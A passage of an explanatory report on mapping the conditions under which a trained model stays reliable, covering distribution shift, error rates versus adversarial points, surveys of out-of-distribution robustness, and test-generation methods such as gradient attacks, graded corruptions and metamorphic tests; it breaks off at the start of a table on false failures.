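# Using adversarial examples to map where a trained model generalises reliably

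## What does it mean to map where a model generalises?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixel values and outputs a label. The model generalises when it also gives correct answers on inputs outside that collection. All useful models generalise to some extent, but the extent is hard to see from outside. A digit reader that errs on 1% of new scans from the post office that supplied its training examples may err on 30% of photographs of envelopes in poor light. Mapping where a model generalises means constructing test inputs that vary in known ways and recording the conditions under which errors stay rare.

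Where a model generalises needs mapping because its training examples don't fully determine how it behaves on other inputs. Infinitely many functions fit the examples but differ elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), begins its discussion of generalisation with this point. Which of these functions training produces depends on the architecture, the optimiser and many other design choices.

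*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple algebraic example. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2. Pairs of values that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

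Neural networks leave far more room for variation than this. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A map therefore describes only one trained model, and a retrained copy needs a new map.

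### The training distribution and departures from it

Developers usually test a model on examples that they kept back from training. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), states the assumption behind this practice, which is that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, here called the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the model's inputs in use. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution.

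Here x is an input and y is its correct label. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x) does not, so any given input keeps the same correct label. Serban and colleagues give the example of changing the brightness of every test image, which should not affect the labels. In label shift, the frequency of each label p(y) changes, but p(x|y) does not, so each label still goes with the same sort of input. For example, if a post office starts serving a district whose postcodes contain many nines, it will see more nines, but people will write them the same way as before. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. Many Europeans write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, which an American reader may read as a 7, so the correct label for the same image can change when a classifier trained in one place is used in the other.

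### What counts as an error

The error set, E, is the set of all inputs on which the model gives a wrong answer. Identifying these inputs requires an oracle, which is whatever determines the correct answer for a generated input. It can be a rule, a simulator, a person or another model.

Mapping where a model generalises also requires deciding which inputs matter, because a neural network produces an output for any list of numbers of the right length, including random noise. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) therefore separate failures inside the validity domain, the inputs that the system is required to handle, from failures outside it. They generated roads for a simulated self-driving car and checked the roads on which it began to fail against American highway design guidelines. A well-trained lane-keeping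 system failed almost only on roads that broke the guidelines. A poorly trained one also failed on many ordinary roads, and only these failures are a serious fault, since the system is required to handle such roads.

An adversarial example is a valid input that someone deliberately constructed or searched for to make the model err, although the right answer is clear. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a sample whose classification an attacker can change to any class, often with a minimal alteration. For mapping, the person looking for such inputs need not be an attacker.

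### Rates and points

An error set has no error rate. A rate appears only when a distribution puts weight on the inputs. For a distribution q it is the probability that a random draw lands in the error set:

err(q) = Pr[x ∈ E], with x drawn from q.

A model with a fixed error set can have an error rate of 1% under one distribution and 30% under another, so the claim "this model is reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

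An adversarial search returns individual members of the error set E. Finding one proves that E is not empty, but doesn't show how probable E is under q. Finding ten thousand shows hardly more, because the search selected them for being errors. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which looks for valid starting conditions under which learned simulators mispredict what happens next, cautions that its collections of failures do not estimate how common failure is in deployment. Conversely, a very low error rate is compatible with there being an error near every input.

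The error rate is the right measure when inputs vary through ordinary causes such as weather, handwriting or chance. But an attacker will deliberately choose inputs that cause errors, however rare they are. UK AISI notes that safety arguments based on average-case behaviour give little assurance where an attacker can force the model into rare states.

A map needs more than one distribution. Let t be a setting, such as an angle or a noise level or several such numbers together, and let q(t) be the distribution of test inputs at that setting. Write err(t) for the error rate under q(t). For a chosen bound α, the reliable region is

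R = { t : err(t) ≤ α }.

If the right answers themselves move with t, as in concept shift, the error set moves too and one has to write E(t).

The easiest way to get such a family is to draw an example from the training distribution and transform the input while keeping its label. Other families change the process that generates the data. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) indexes its family by a parameter that equals zero at the training distribution. Its running example is a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. Two numbers shift the odds that healthy and sick patients get tested, and the paper plots the model's loss against both. The loss is highest for a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. No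 such hospital exists, so the paper bounds the two numbers before searching for the worst case.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a concept similar to the reliable region, called a "competence envelope". This is a set of operating conditions within which both the model's predictions and the explanations offered for them must stay within guaranteed limits. The reliable region defined above covers only the predictions.

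### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A classifier of handwritten digits learned from upright scans at normal brightness. A tester takes 1,000 fresh scans for each cell of a grid, rotates them, dims them, and counts the errors. The oracle is a rule: rotation and dimming leave the label alone. (The rule holds for the angles in the table. At 180° a 6 has become a 9, and the validity domain has run out well before that.)

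| Rotation | Brightness 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 15° | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 9.4% |
| 30° | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| 45° | 11.8% | 12.6% | 18.3% | 31.0% |

With a 5% bound on the error rate, eight of the sixteen cells pass: three at 0° rotation, three at 15° and two at 30°. The limits on rotation and brightness depend on each other, since a 30° rotation passes at 75% brightness but fails at 50%. One passing cell is uncertain because the model made 42 errors on 1,000 images, a rate of 4.2%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 5.5%.

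The cell at 15° and full brightness passes comfortably. The tester picks a 4 from it that the model classifies correctly, then runs a search that changes the grey value of each of the image's 784 pixels by a small amount. The search finds an image that the model labels 9. Everyone who looks at it still sees a 4, tilted by 15°, at full brightness.

The cell still passes. A rate of 1.3% already allowed for 13 errors in 1,000, so one more error doesn't contradict it. The new image is in the cell because its rotation and brightness match, but the search varied hundreds of other properties and arrived at a pattern that rotating and dimming real scans would almost never produce. The tester has learned that the error set comes very close to inputs the model gets right. If the same search succeeded on all 1,000 images, the measured error rate would be 100%, but for a different distribution, in which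 each scan is drawn, rotated, dimmed and then attacked. Attack strength would be a third axis, and the region would have to shrink along it.

The error rates also depend on factors the grid doesn't vary, such as how often each digit appears. Suppose that all the errors at 30° and full brightness fall on sevens, which make up a tenth of the scans. The cell passes with an error rate of 3.7%, but the model misclassifies 37% of the sevens in it. In a district where three in ten digits are sevens, the error rate at the same rotation and brightness would be about 11%. This kind of change in class frequencies is called label shift.

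Real maps are less tidy than the staircase. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rendered three-dimensional objects from different camera angles and plotted each classifier's score for the right class against azimuth and elevation. One network, InceptionV3, was very confident over wide areas, but within them were sharp drops, which Hamdi and Ghanem call traps. For a teapot, a small turn of the camera took the score from 100% to almost zero. A fine enough grid over the camera angles will find drops like these, but no such grid will find the altered 4, because that alteration isn't a change in camera angle.

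### The 2013 discovery

Researchers found the gap between rates and points before anyone drew such maps. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They report that they succeeded for every sample and every network they studied, with altered images that a person could hardly tell from the originals. They named these images "adversarial examples".

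Their figures for a small digit classifier show the gap. Changes found by search, averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale where black to white is 1), raised the network's error on its training images to 100%. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, gave 0% error, and noise of 0.3 gave 5%. A tester who accepted up to 5% error and varied only random noise would have passed this network at both noise levels.

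Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They also called them blind spots whose structure is connected to the data distribution "in a non-obvious way". They found evidence of a cause beyond the single network by splitting the digit data into two halves and training networks on each. Changes built against a network trained on one half, scaled up to a size of 0.1, made a network trained on the other half err on 43% of test images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. They guessed that a network could generalise so well and still have errors next to virtually every input because the error set might be extremely improbable yet dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals. They said they did not know how often such inputs turn up.

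NIST lists earlier attacks, on linear spam filters, from 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the optimisation method in 2013. Serban and colleagues point out that the early spam attacks could alter every character of an e-mail. The 2013 attacks were surprising because they needed to change so little.

### Four choices behind any map

Whoever draws a map settles four things: the axes, the generator that produces inputs at each setting, the oracle, and the error bound.

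What the map can show depends mostly on its axes. A single axis, distance from the training data, often works. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trained 336 machine-learned stand-ins for parts of a climate model, each on one season, and tested them on the other seasons of the same region. Error rose systematically with the statistical distance between the seasons, though in some cases it did not rise at all. But a model can also do better on data that lies farther away. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in code. One detector was right on 57.4% of the samples that differed in time, which lay farthest from the training data, but on only 51.7% of the code from unfamiliar projects, which lay nearer. More axes would separate such cases, but the number of cells grows quickly.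 Hamdi and Ghanem give it as Nⁿ, for N values on each of n axes, so twenty values on two axes make 400 cells, and on six axes 64 million.

Two generators with the same purpose can reach different inputs. Riccio and Tonella bend the curves that make up a digit instead of changing individual pixels, so the result still looks like handwriting. Their search collects the frontier, which consists of pairs of similar inputs where the model gets one right and the other wrong. The generator also limits the choice of oracle. A rule can serve as the oracle as long as the transformation clearly preserves the label. Once a bent 5 starts to look like a 6, a person has to judge it, and Riccio and Tonella recruited 20 people online to assess their digits.

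The bound depends on the consequences of a failure, not on the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets the permitted generalisation error equal to the highest failure probability that the system's safety case allows. It also treats fragility under unusual inputs as a sign that the engineers defined the operating conditions, and the distribution of inputs over them, too narrowly. In the invented grid, two cells meet a bound of 1% and eleven meet a bound of 10%, with the same model and the same tests.

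## What do the surveys of out-of-distribution robustness cover?

Surveys of out-of-distribution robustness often place three tasks side by side, which are accuracy on new data, predicting that accuracy without labels, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. Researchers have developed separate methods for each, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the second task with the example of a diagnostic model trained on medical images of patients in Beijing and Shanghai. Hospitals in Guangzhou are thinking of using the model and want an estimate of its accuracy before any doctor has labelled a Guangzhou image. The same hospitals may also want to know whether the model will be right about their own patients, or want software that flags images unlike those in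 the training data.

### The surveys and their schemes

Most surveys deal with accuracy, particularly how to train a model that maintains it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, cover the whole problem, which they define as learning for a test distribution that differs from the training distribution and is unknown during training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, cover the case where a developer has data from some domains, such as photographs and paintings, but none from the domain where the model will be used. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) compares methods by what they assume about the data. Every method needs such assumptions, because nothing a model has learned will carry over to a test distribution unrelated to the training distribution.

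Yu and colleagues survey the evaluation of existing models. They argue that it is more practical to find out where a given model works, because no training method has done well across all kinds of shift. Four of the survey's five authors also wrote the survey by Liu and colleagues, so the two surveys largely reflect one group's view. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, approach evaluation from software engineering. They define a bug as any imperfection that makes a system behave differently from its requirements, and they review 144 papers on finding bugs.

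*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) is the main survey of research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. It unites five lines of work: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues want one model both to classify unusual examples of the classes it was trained on and to reject examples of any other class.

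| Survey | What it sorts, and how | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training methods, by the part of the learning process they change: representation, model or objective | Methods that use data from the test distribution |
| Zhou and colleagues | Training methods, by family, such as domain alignment, meta-learning, data augmentation and ensembles | Methods that use data from the target domain |
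| Yu and colleagues | Evaluation methods, by the test data they need: labelled, unlabelled or none | Adversarial attacks; tasks other than supervised learning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tests, by property, component, workflow step and application | Work after June 2019 |
| *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Detection methods, by task | Accuracy on shifted inputs that the model should handle |
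| Tamang and colleagues | Methods for handling shift, by kind of shift | New experiments that compare the methods on equal terms |

"Concept shift" has different meanings in these surveys. Liu and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x), as with the handwritten 1s and 7s above. Tamang and colleagues give a similar formula, but their main example is a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The fox's label has not changed, but the classifier cannot produce it, so the classifier can only be right by refusing to answer. Whether it has to refuse depends on the validity domain.

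### Evaluation with labels, without labels and without data

A tester who has labelled examples from a shifted distribution can evaluate a model by running it on them and counting errors, but such examples are hard to get. Dataset makers have varied the style of images, their backgrounds, the location of the camera and the hospital that took the scan, but Yu and colleagues note that most image datasets cover only one kind of shift. The usual score is accuracy on the worst group for datasets about subpopulations, such as demographic groups, and average accuracy for datasets about new domains. The choice of score can matter a great deal. In the invented digit example above, an average error of 3.7% went with an error of 37% on sevens. The paper that introduced DomainBed, a widely used benchmark, showed that methods gain accuracy when developers tune their settings on the test data, and it advises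 tuning only on data from the training distribution.

Without labels, the tester can only predict accuracy. One method, average threshold confidence, assumes that a model's errors are mostly the answers it is least confident about. In an invented example, the diagnostic model errs on 8% of images from Beijing and Shanghai, and its confidence falls below 0.7 on 8% of them. If its confidence falls below 0.7 on 20% of the Guangzhou images, the method predicts a 20% error rate for those images. Such methods work poorly when the mix of groups changes, because a model that has learned a shortcut for the majority can be confidently wrong about a minority.

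Without test data, the tester has to work from properties of the model or its training data. Yu and colleagues list four: robustness to the worst distribution in a chosen set, stability, invariance across training environments, and flatness, which means that small changes to the model's parameters barely affect its loss. The evidence for some of these is mixed. For example, one study in the survey found that flatter models tended to cope worse with shift, although researchers had expected them to cope better.

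Stability comes closest to the idea of a map. It measures how far a distribution p has to shift before the model's error rate reaches an unacceptable level α:

I(α) = min { KL(q‖p) : err(q) ≥ α }.

KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they come apart. Suppose that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the error rate under p is e, which is below α, and that q may reweight inputs in any way. The smallest shift that reaches α then makes all the erroneous inputs more common by one factor and all the others less common by another. The result is

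I(α) = α ln(α/e) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − e)).

For the digit reader, with a bound of 5%, upright scans at full brightness (e = 0.8%) give 0.051, and scans at 30° (e = 3.7%) give 0.002, a margin about 24 times smaller. The formula uses no information about the model except e, so a model whose errors all fall on sevens gets the same value as one with the same e whose errors are spread evenly across all ten digits. The value therefore measures how close the model is to failing the bound, but doesn't identify which shift would cause the failure. To find that shift, the tester has to restrict the reweighting to named properties, as Thams and colleagues did with doctors' decisions to order a laboratory test.

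### Why detecting a shifted input does not show whether the model is right

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input came from the training distribution, not whether the model labels it correctly. Consider a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. A cartoon cat is outside the training distribution, but the model may well label it correctly. A dark photograph of a dog may come from the same source as the training data, and the model may still call it a cat. A picture of an airplane is out-of-distribution, and both available labels are wrong. If the model gave those labels, a perfect detector would flag the correctly labelled cartoon along with the airplane, and pass the mislabelled dog.

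Existing detectors are also far from perfect, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that refining them will not fix this. The popular methods examine a classifier trained only on the in-distribution classes. Some measure whether an input's internal features are far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither measurement shows whether the input came from another distribution, because the classifier has had to learn only what separates its own classes. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares a feature that separates the two.

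Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tried to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily in its features. They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the Mahalanobis distance, a standard distance score, reached 0.537.

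Li and colleagues also tested how much better a detector could do with the same features. They trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and foreign images, which a real detector would not have, and it still could not separate them cleanly on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible. This is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate more, but a real detector has much less information than either classifier. They also found that the features that best reveal one foreign dataset can make it harder to detect others, so a developer who does not know which shift to expect cannot choose the right features in advance.

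The best reply is that a crude distance score can help users decide when to stop relying on the model, if they have something safer to fall back on. They rarely need to know which distribution an input came from. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for probes, which here are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states and estimate whether its answer is correct. The system uses the same Mahalanobis score that failed on the dogs to measure how far an input lies from the probe's training data. As that distance grows, it gives less weight to the probe and more to a simpler signal, the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer.

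Each method's score measures how well it ranked answers from least to most reliable, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. On short answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the probe alone fell from 0.63 on familiar data to 0.32 when it was trained only on a single dataset for a different task. The combined system fell only from 0.66 to 0.57, so the distance score was useful even though it is a poor detector. The benefit was limited, because the simpler signal alone scored 0.57 in every setting and the combination beat it only on data close to the probe's training data. On long answers, the simpler signal was no better than chance, and falling back on it lowered the score on familiar data from 0.32 for the probe alone to 0.20 for the combination. Such a system also wouldn't help with inputs like the dogs, which the distance score rates as familiar.

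### How uneven the evidence is

The surveys mostly cover images and supervised learning. Of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues collected, around 120 tested supervised learning, three tested unsupervised learning and one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Researchers have since studied reinforcement learning more, but the results are hard to combine. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that papers make broad robustness claims based on particular disturbances, and that evidence from one combination of conditions doesn't establish robustness under another.

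Tables of records, such as those on incomes or traffic accidents, have received much less attention than images. Yu and colleagues report on WHYSHIFT, a benchmark with 22 tabular settings, whose creators found that the relationship between inputs and answers, p(y|x), often changes in tables, while in images and text the shift is mostly in the inputs. This is probably because tables often omit variables that affect the answer. It makes test inputs harder to construct for tables than for images. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after being rotated by ten degrees, but adding ten years to a person's age in a table of incomes may change the correct answer, and often nobody knows by how much.

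For language models, it is often unclear what counts as out-of-distribution, because developers first train them on enormous collections of text that may already contain the test questions or something very close to them. Yu and colleagues call the design of a fair evaluation an open problem. Newly collected data solves it only until someone adds that data to a later training set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, adds shifts that have no counterpart in a set of photographs, such as new laws, new software tools and a change in the automated judge that scores the answers. In this report's terms, a change of judge is a change of oracle, so the error rate can change even when the model and its inputs stay the same.

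The general survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) covers language models in its section on detection. It reports that further training on familiar text can make unfamiliar text easier to detect. Yu and colleagues mention a survey of evaluation that covers only language.

Comparing results across papers is risky even within one kind of data. Tamang and colleagues chart each method's best reported result from the original papers without re-running the experiments, so a gap between two methods may come from a difference in set-up.

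Stacey and colleagues show how large such differences can be in one small field. As a side analysis, they reviewed 16 papers, published from 2024 onwards, on probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty. The review does not cover image classifiers or OOD robustness in general. Thirteen of the papers ran OOD tests, and no two of the thirteen used the same combination of OOD datasets, though individual datasets could recur. Stacey and colleagues state that 54% tested only one kind of shift. However, the table in their appendix marks six of the thirteen (46%) as testing one kind, seven as testing two, and none as testing all three kinds that it lists.

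The same table records whether each paper compared its method with a strong probe and with a strong method that needs no training. Seven papers reported that their method beat every alternative tested on shifted data, but none made both comparisons, which weakens their results.

Testing only one kind of shift can make a method look robust when it fails under another, as experiments by Stacey and colleagues show. One hybrid method scored 0.59 on short answers when its training data came from a mixture of other datasets, slightly above its 0.58 on familiar data. When the training data came from a single other dataset for the same task, it scored −0.14, which is worse than chance.

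### Where constructed tests fit

The surveys place deliberately constructed tests in several categories. Yu and colleagues put synthetic data and corrupted images under testing with labels, and searches for the worst distribution under properties that need no test data. Liu and colleagues put three variants of ImageNet in a category called "pseudo-real shifts". ImageNet-C consists of corrupted photographs, ImageNet-R of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A of unaltered photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Grouping them hides a difference that matters for mapping where a model is reliable. The makers of ImageNet-C chose corruptions without looking at individual errors, so it yields an error rate for those corruptions. A model's score on ImageNet-A gives no such rate because the photographs were selected for errors.

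Constructed inputs fit most naturally into the testing workflow that Zhang and colleagues describe. The tester samples or generates inputs, finds an oracle, runs the model and reports the bugs. Testing continues after release because test data collected beforehand usually fail to represent future data.

Adversarial examples mostly have their own literature. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, describes a common division of robustness into adversarial, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural, which concerns changes that arise in use. Each has its own benchmarks, such as RobustBench for attacks and WILDS for natural shifts. In their introduction, Yu and colleagues list adversarial attacks as a separate challenge, alongside privacy leakage. Tamang and colleagues cite adversarial examples at the start as evidence that subtle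 changes can matter.

The two fields overlap somewhat. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) keeps the two categories but notes that distribution shift can occur in both, since an attacker can cause one on purpose. Papers about the relation between the fields cite work from both. For example, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) lists the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues alongside WILDS and the work that introduced ImageNet-C. None of these surveys counts citations between the fields, so the evidence that the fields are largely separate comes from benchmarks, headings and reference lists.

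The most direct link between the two fields is a training method called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which Liu and colleagues review at length. DRO trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training distribution. The shifts it protects against depend on how distance is measured. Under an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence above, the distributions within ρ are all reweightings of inputs that the training distribution can already produce. Such a reweighting can make sevens three times as common, but it can't include the altered 4 from the digit example if the training distribution never produces that image.

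The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is the smallest average distance inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it allows for new inputs. Suppose an attacker alters every scan by at most ρ without changing its correct label. Pairing each scan with its altered version gives an average movement of at most ρ, so the distribution of attacked scans lies inside the set. The worst distribution in the set is therefore at least as damaging as the attack, and a model that does well on it will also withstand the attack.

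Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guarantees performance only for the distributions in a chosen set. Liu and colleagues report that a set wide enough to include the shifts that occur in practice is often so wide that the model makes decisions with low confidence. They also cite a proof that, in classification, DRO can produce the model that is best for the training distribution alone, because the set allows too many distributions.

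## How are the test cases generated, and when does one count as a failure?

Most test generators start from a seed, an input whose correct answer the tester knows, and change it in a way that should leave the answer known. This avoids the labelling that makes data from a shifted distribution so expensive. The kind of change determines how far the tests can get from the seeds and how the results can mislead. An apparent error may not be real if the change leaves the correct answer uncertain, and a generator that searches poorly will miss real errors.

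### Gradient search around a seed

A network's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each input number increased slightly, and anyone who has the model's parameters can compute it quickly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient to replace the slow optimisation behind the 2013 discovery with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method moves every input number by the same small amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss L:

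x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For example, a classifier with two inputs between 0 and 1 might compute the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3 and answer "yes" if s is positive. The input (0.6, 0.5) has a score of 0.4, and "yes" is the correct answer. The gradient of the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is about (−0.80, 0.40) at this input. Its signs are (−1, +1), so a step with ε = 0.15 lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.45, 0.65). The score is now 0.9 − 0.65 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the classifier answers "no".

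Each input has already moved as far as the limit allows in the direction that lowers the score, so no other change within the limit lowers it further. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact in this sense for logistic regression. Random changes within the same limit would cause an error only about once in 144 tries.

The step's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier has n inputs with weights of average size m, the step shifts its score by εmn. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out, so if the weights are all the same size, they typically shift the score by only εm√n. The step is then √n times as strong as noise, or 28 times for a digit image with 784 pixels. In a test on telling 3s from 7s, a step of ε = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error from 1.6% to 99%.

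Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this claim and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the gradient sign step than in random directions. The step often works anyway, but one long step is a crude way to search if the gradient changes along the way.

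Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the length of a step, and the projection Π pulls back any input number that has moved more than ε from its original value. In the two-input example with α = 0.1, the first step reaches (0.5, 0.6), where the score is 0.1 and the answer is still right. The second reaches (0.4, 0.7), which is too far from the seed, so the projection returns it to (0.45, 0.65). PGD gains nothing here because the classifier is linear, but on a network it can follow a curved path.

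The gradient search can also get stuck on a minor peak of the loss, so testers run it from several random starting points within the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that no search using gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

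Gradient search needs labelled seeds and the model's gradients, and it reaches only a small box around each seed.

### Graded corruptions

A corruption does not depend on the model under test, so the tester only needs to run the model and count errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruption programs to ImageNet's validation photographs. The programs fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Each program has five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where possible, the effect also varies between photographs at the same severity, so each one gets a different fog pattern, for example. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how models handle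 unfamiliar ones.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet. The Corruption Error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)],

and the mean over all 15 corruptions, mCE, is the headline score. In the original tests, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. On clean photographs, it erred on 23.9%, and AlexNet on 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. ResNet-50 therefore kept less of its advantage on corrupted photographs than its accuracy on clean ones would suggest.

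The separate error rates are more useful than the headline score for mapping where a model is reliable. Suppose one model errs on 10% of images at the first four severities of fog and 60% at the fifth, while another errs on 20% at all five. Both have the same Corruption Error. But if the error rate must stay below 15%, the first model is reliable up to severity 4 and the second fails at every severity. The separate rates show where errors begin, but only for conditions that someone thought to program. A later section discusses whether they carry over to natural photographs.

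### Changes of pose, lighting and shape

A tester can change the pose of an object or the course of a road by editing a description of the scene and generating a new input from it. Adding noise to a photograph can't make these changes. Editing the scene is straightforward with a simulator or renderer, as when Hamdi and Ghanem varied camera angles. The tester chooses values for the angle or the lighting, renders the image and runs the model. A guided search then alters the values that brought the model closest to an error and repeats the process. The search needs no gradients, and the description usually supplies the correct label, since a teapot rendered from another side is still a teapot.

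The drawback is that someone has to build the description. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested their curve-bending tool, DeepJanus, on digits but found no comparable description for the varied photographs in ImageNet.

A generative model learns a description from data instead. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image that resembles its training images. Sinvad, a tool that uses such a model, adds a random value to one element of the latent vector at a time and uses the classifier's output probabilities to guide the search towards errors. Another tool, Feature Perturbations, alters the output of the generative model's early layers, which represent large features of the image.

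Tools that use a generative model can produce images far from any seed, which pixel changes cannot. Which images they can produce depends on the quality of the model and its training data. The numbers in a latent vector may not correspond to anything a person can name, so an error found this way may be hard to place on a map whose axes are pose and lighting.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test is useful when the tester knows how a change to the input should affect the right answer but doesn't know the answer itself. The tester runs the model on an input x and a changed version T(x), then checks whether the two answers have the expected relation. Tilting an image slightly should leave a classifier's answer unchanged. If the model steers a car, mirroring the camera image should change a steering angle of 10° to the left into 10° to the right.

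If the relation fails, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the test does not show which. Both answers may still be wrong when the relation holds, as when a classifier calls a cat a dog at every tilt.

Even so, such tests can show that a setting lies outside the reliable region. A pair can break the relation only if the model errs on x or on T(x), so

share of pairs that break the relation ≤ err(0) + err(t),

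where err(0) is the error rate on unchanged inputs and err(t) the rate after the change. Suppose earlier tests put err(0) at 1%, and 7% of a large collection of unlabelled pairs break the relation. Apart from sampling error, err(t) must then be at least 6%. The setting fails a bound of 5%, although nobody has labelled any of the pairs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second collection, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is how often the model's answer changes along the sequence, regardless of whether the answers are correct.

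Metamorphic tests can use any unlabelled input, including inputs collected after release, but the assumed relation has to be true. For example, mirroring a road where cars keep right produces one where they keep left, which a system built for driving on the right may not be required to handle.

### False failures

A recorded failure is genuine only if the changed input is still valid and the tester's expected answer for it is correct. Riccio and Tonella checked both conditions for five generators. Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a classifier mislabelled, and four of them also produced 20 ImageNet-style photographs. The intended label was 5 for the digits and house numbers, and pizza for the photographs. Two people judged each image, and 220 people took part in total.

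In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of images that people judged valid. The second is the share of those valid images that still had the intended label. Both figures exclude images on which the two judges disagreed.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
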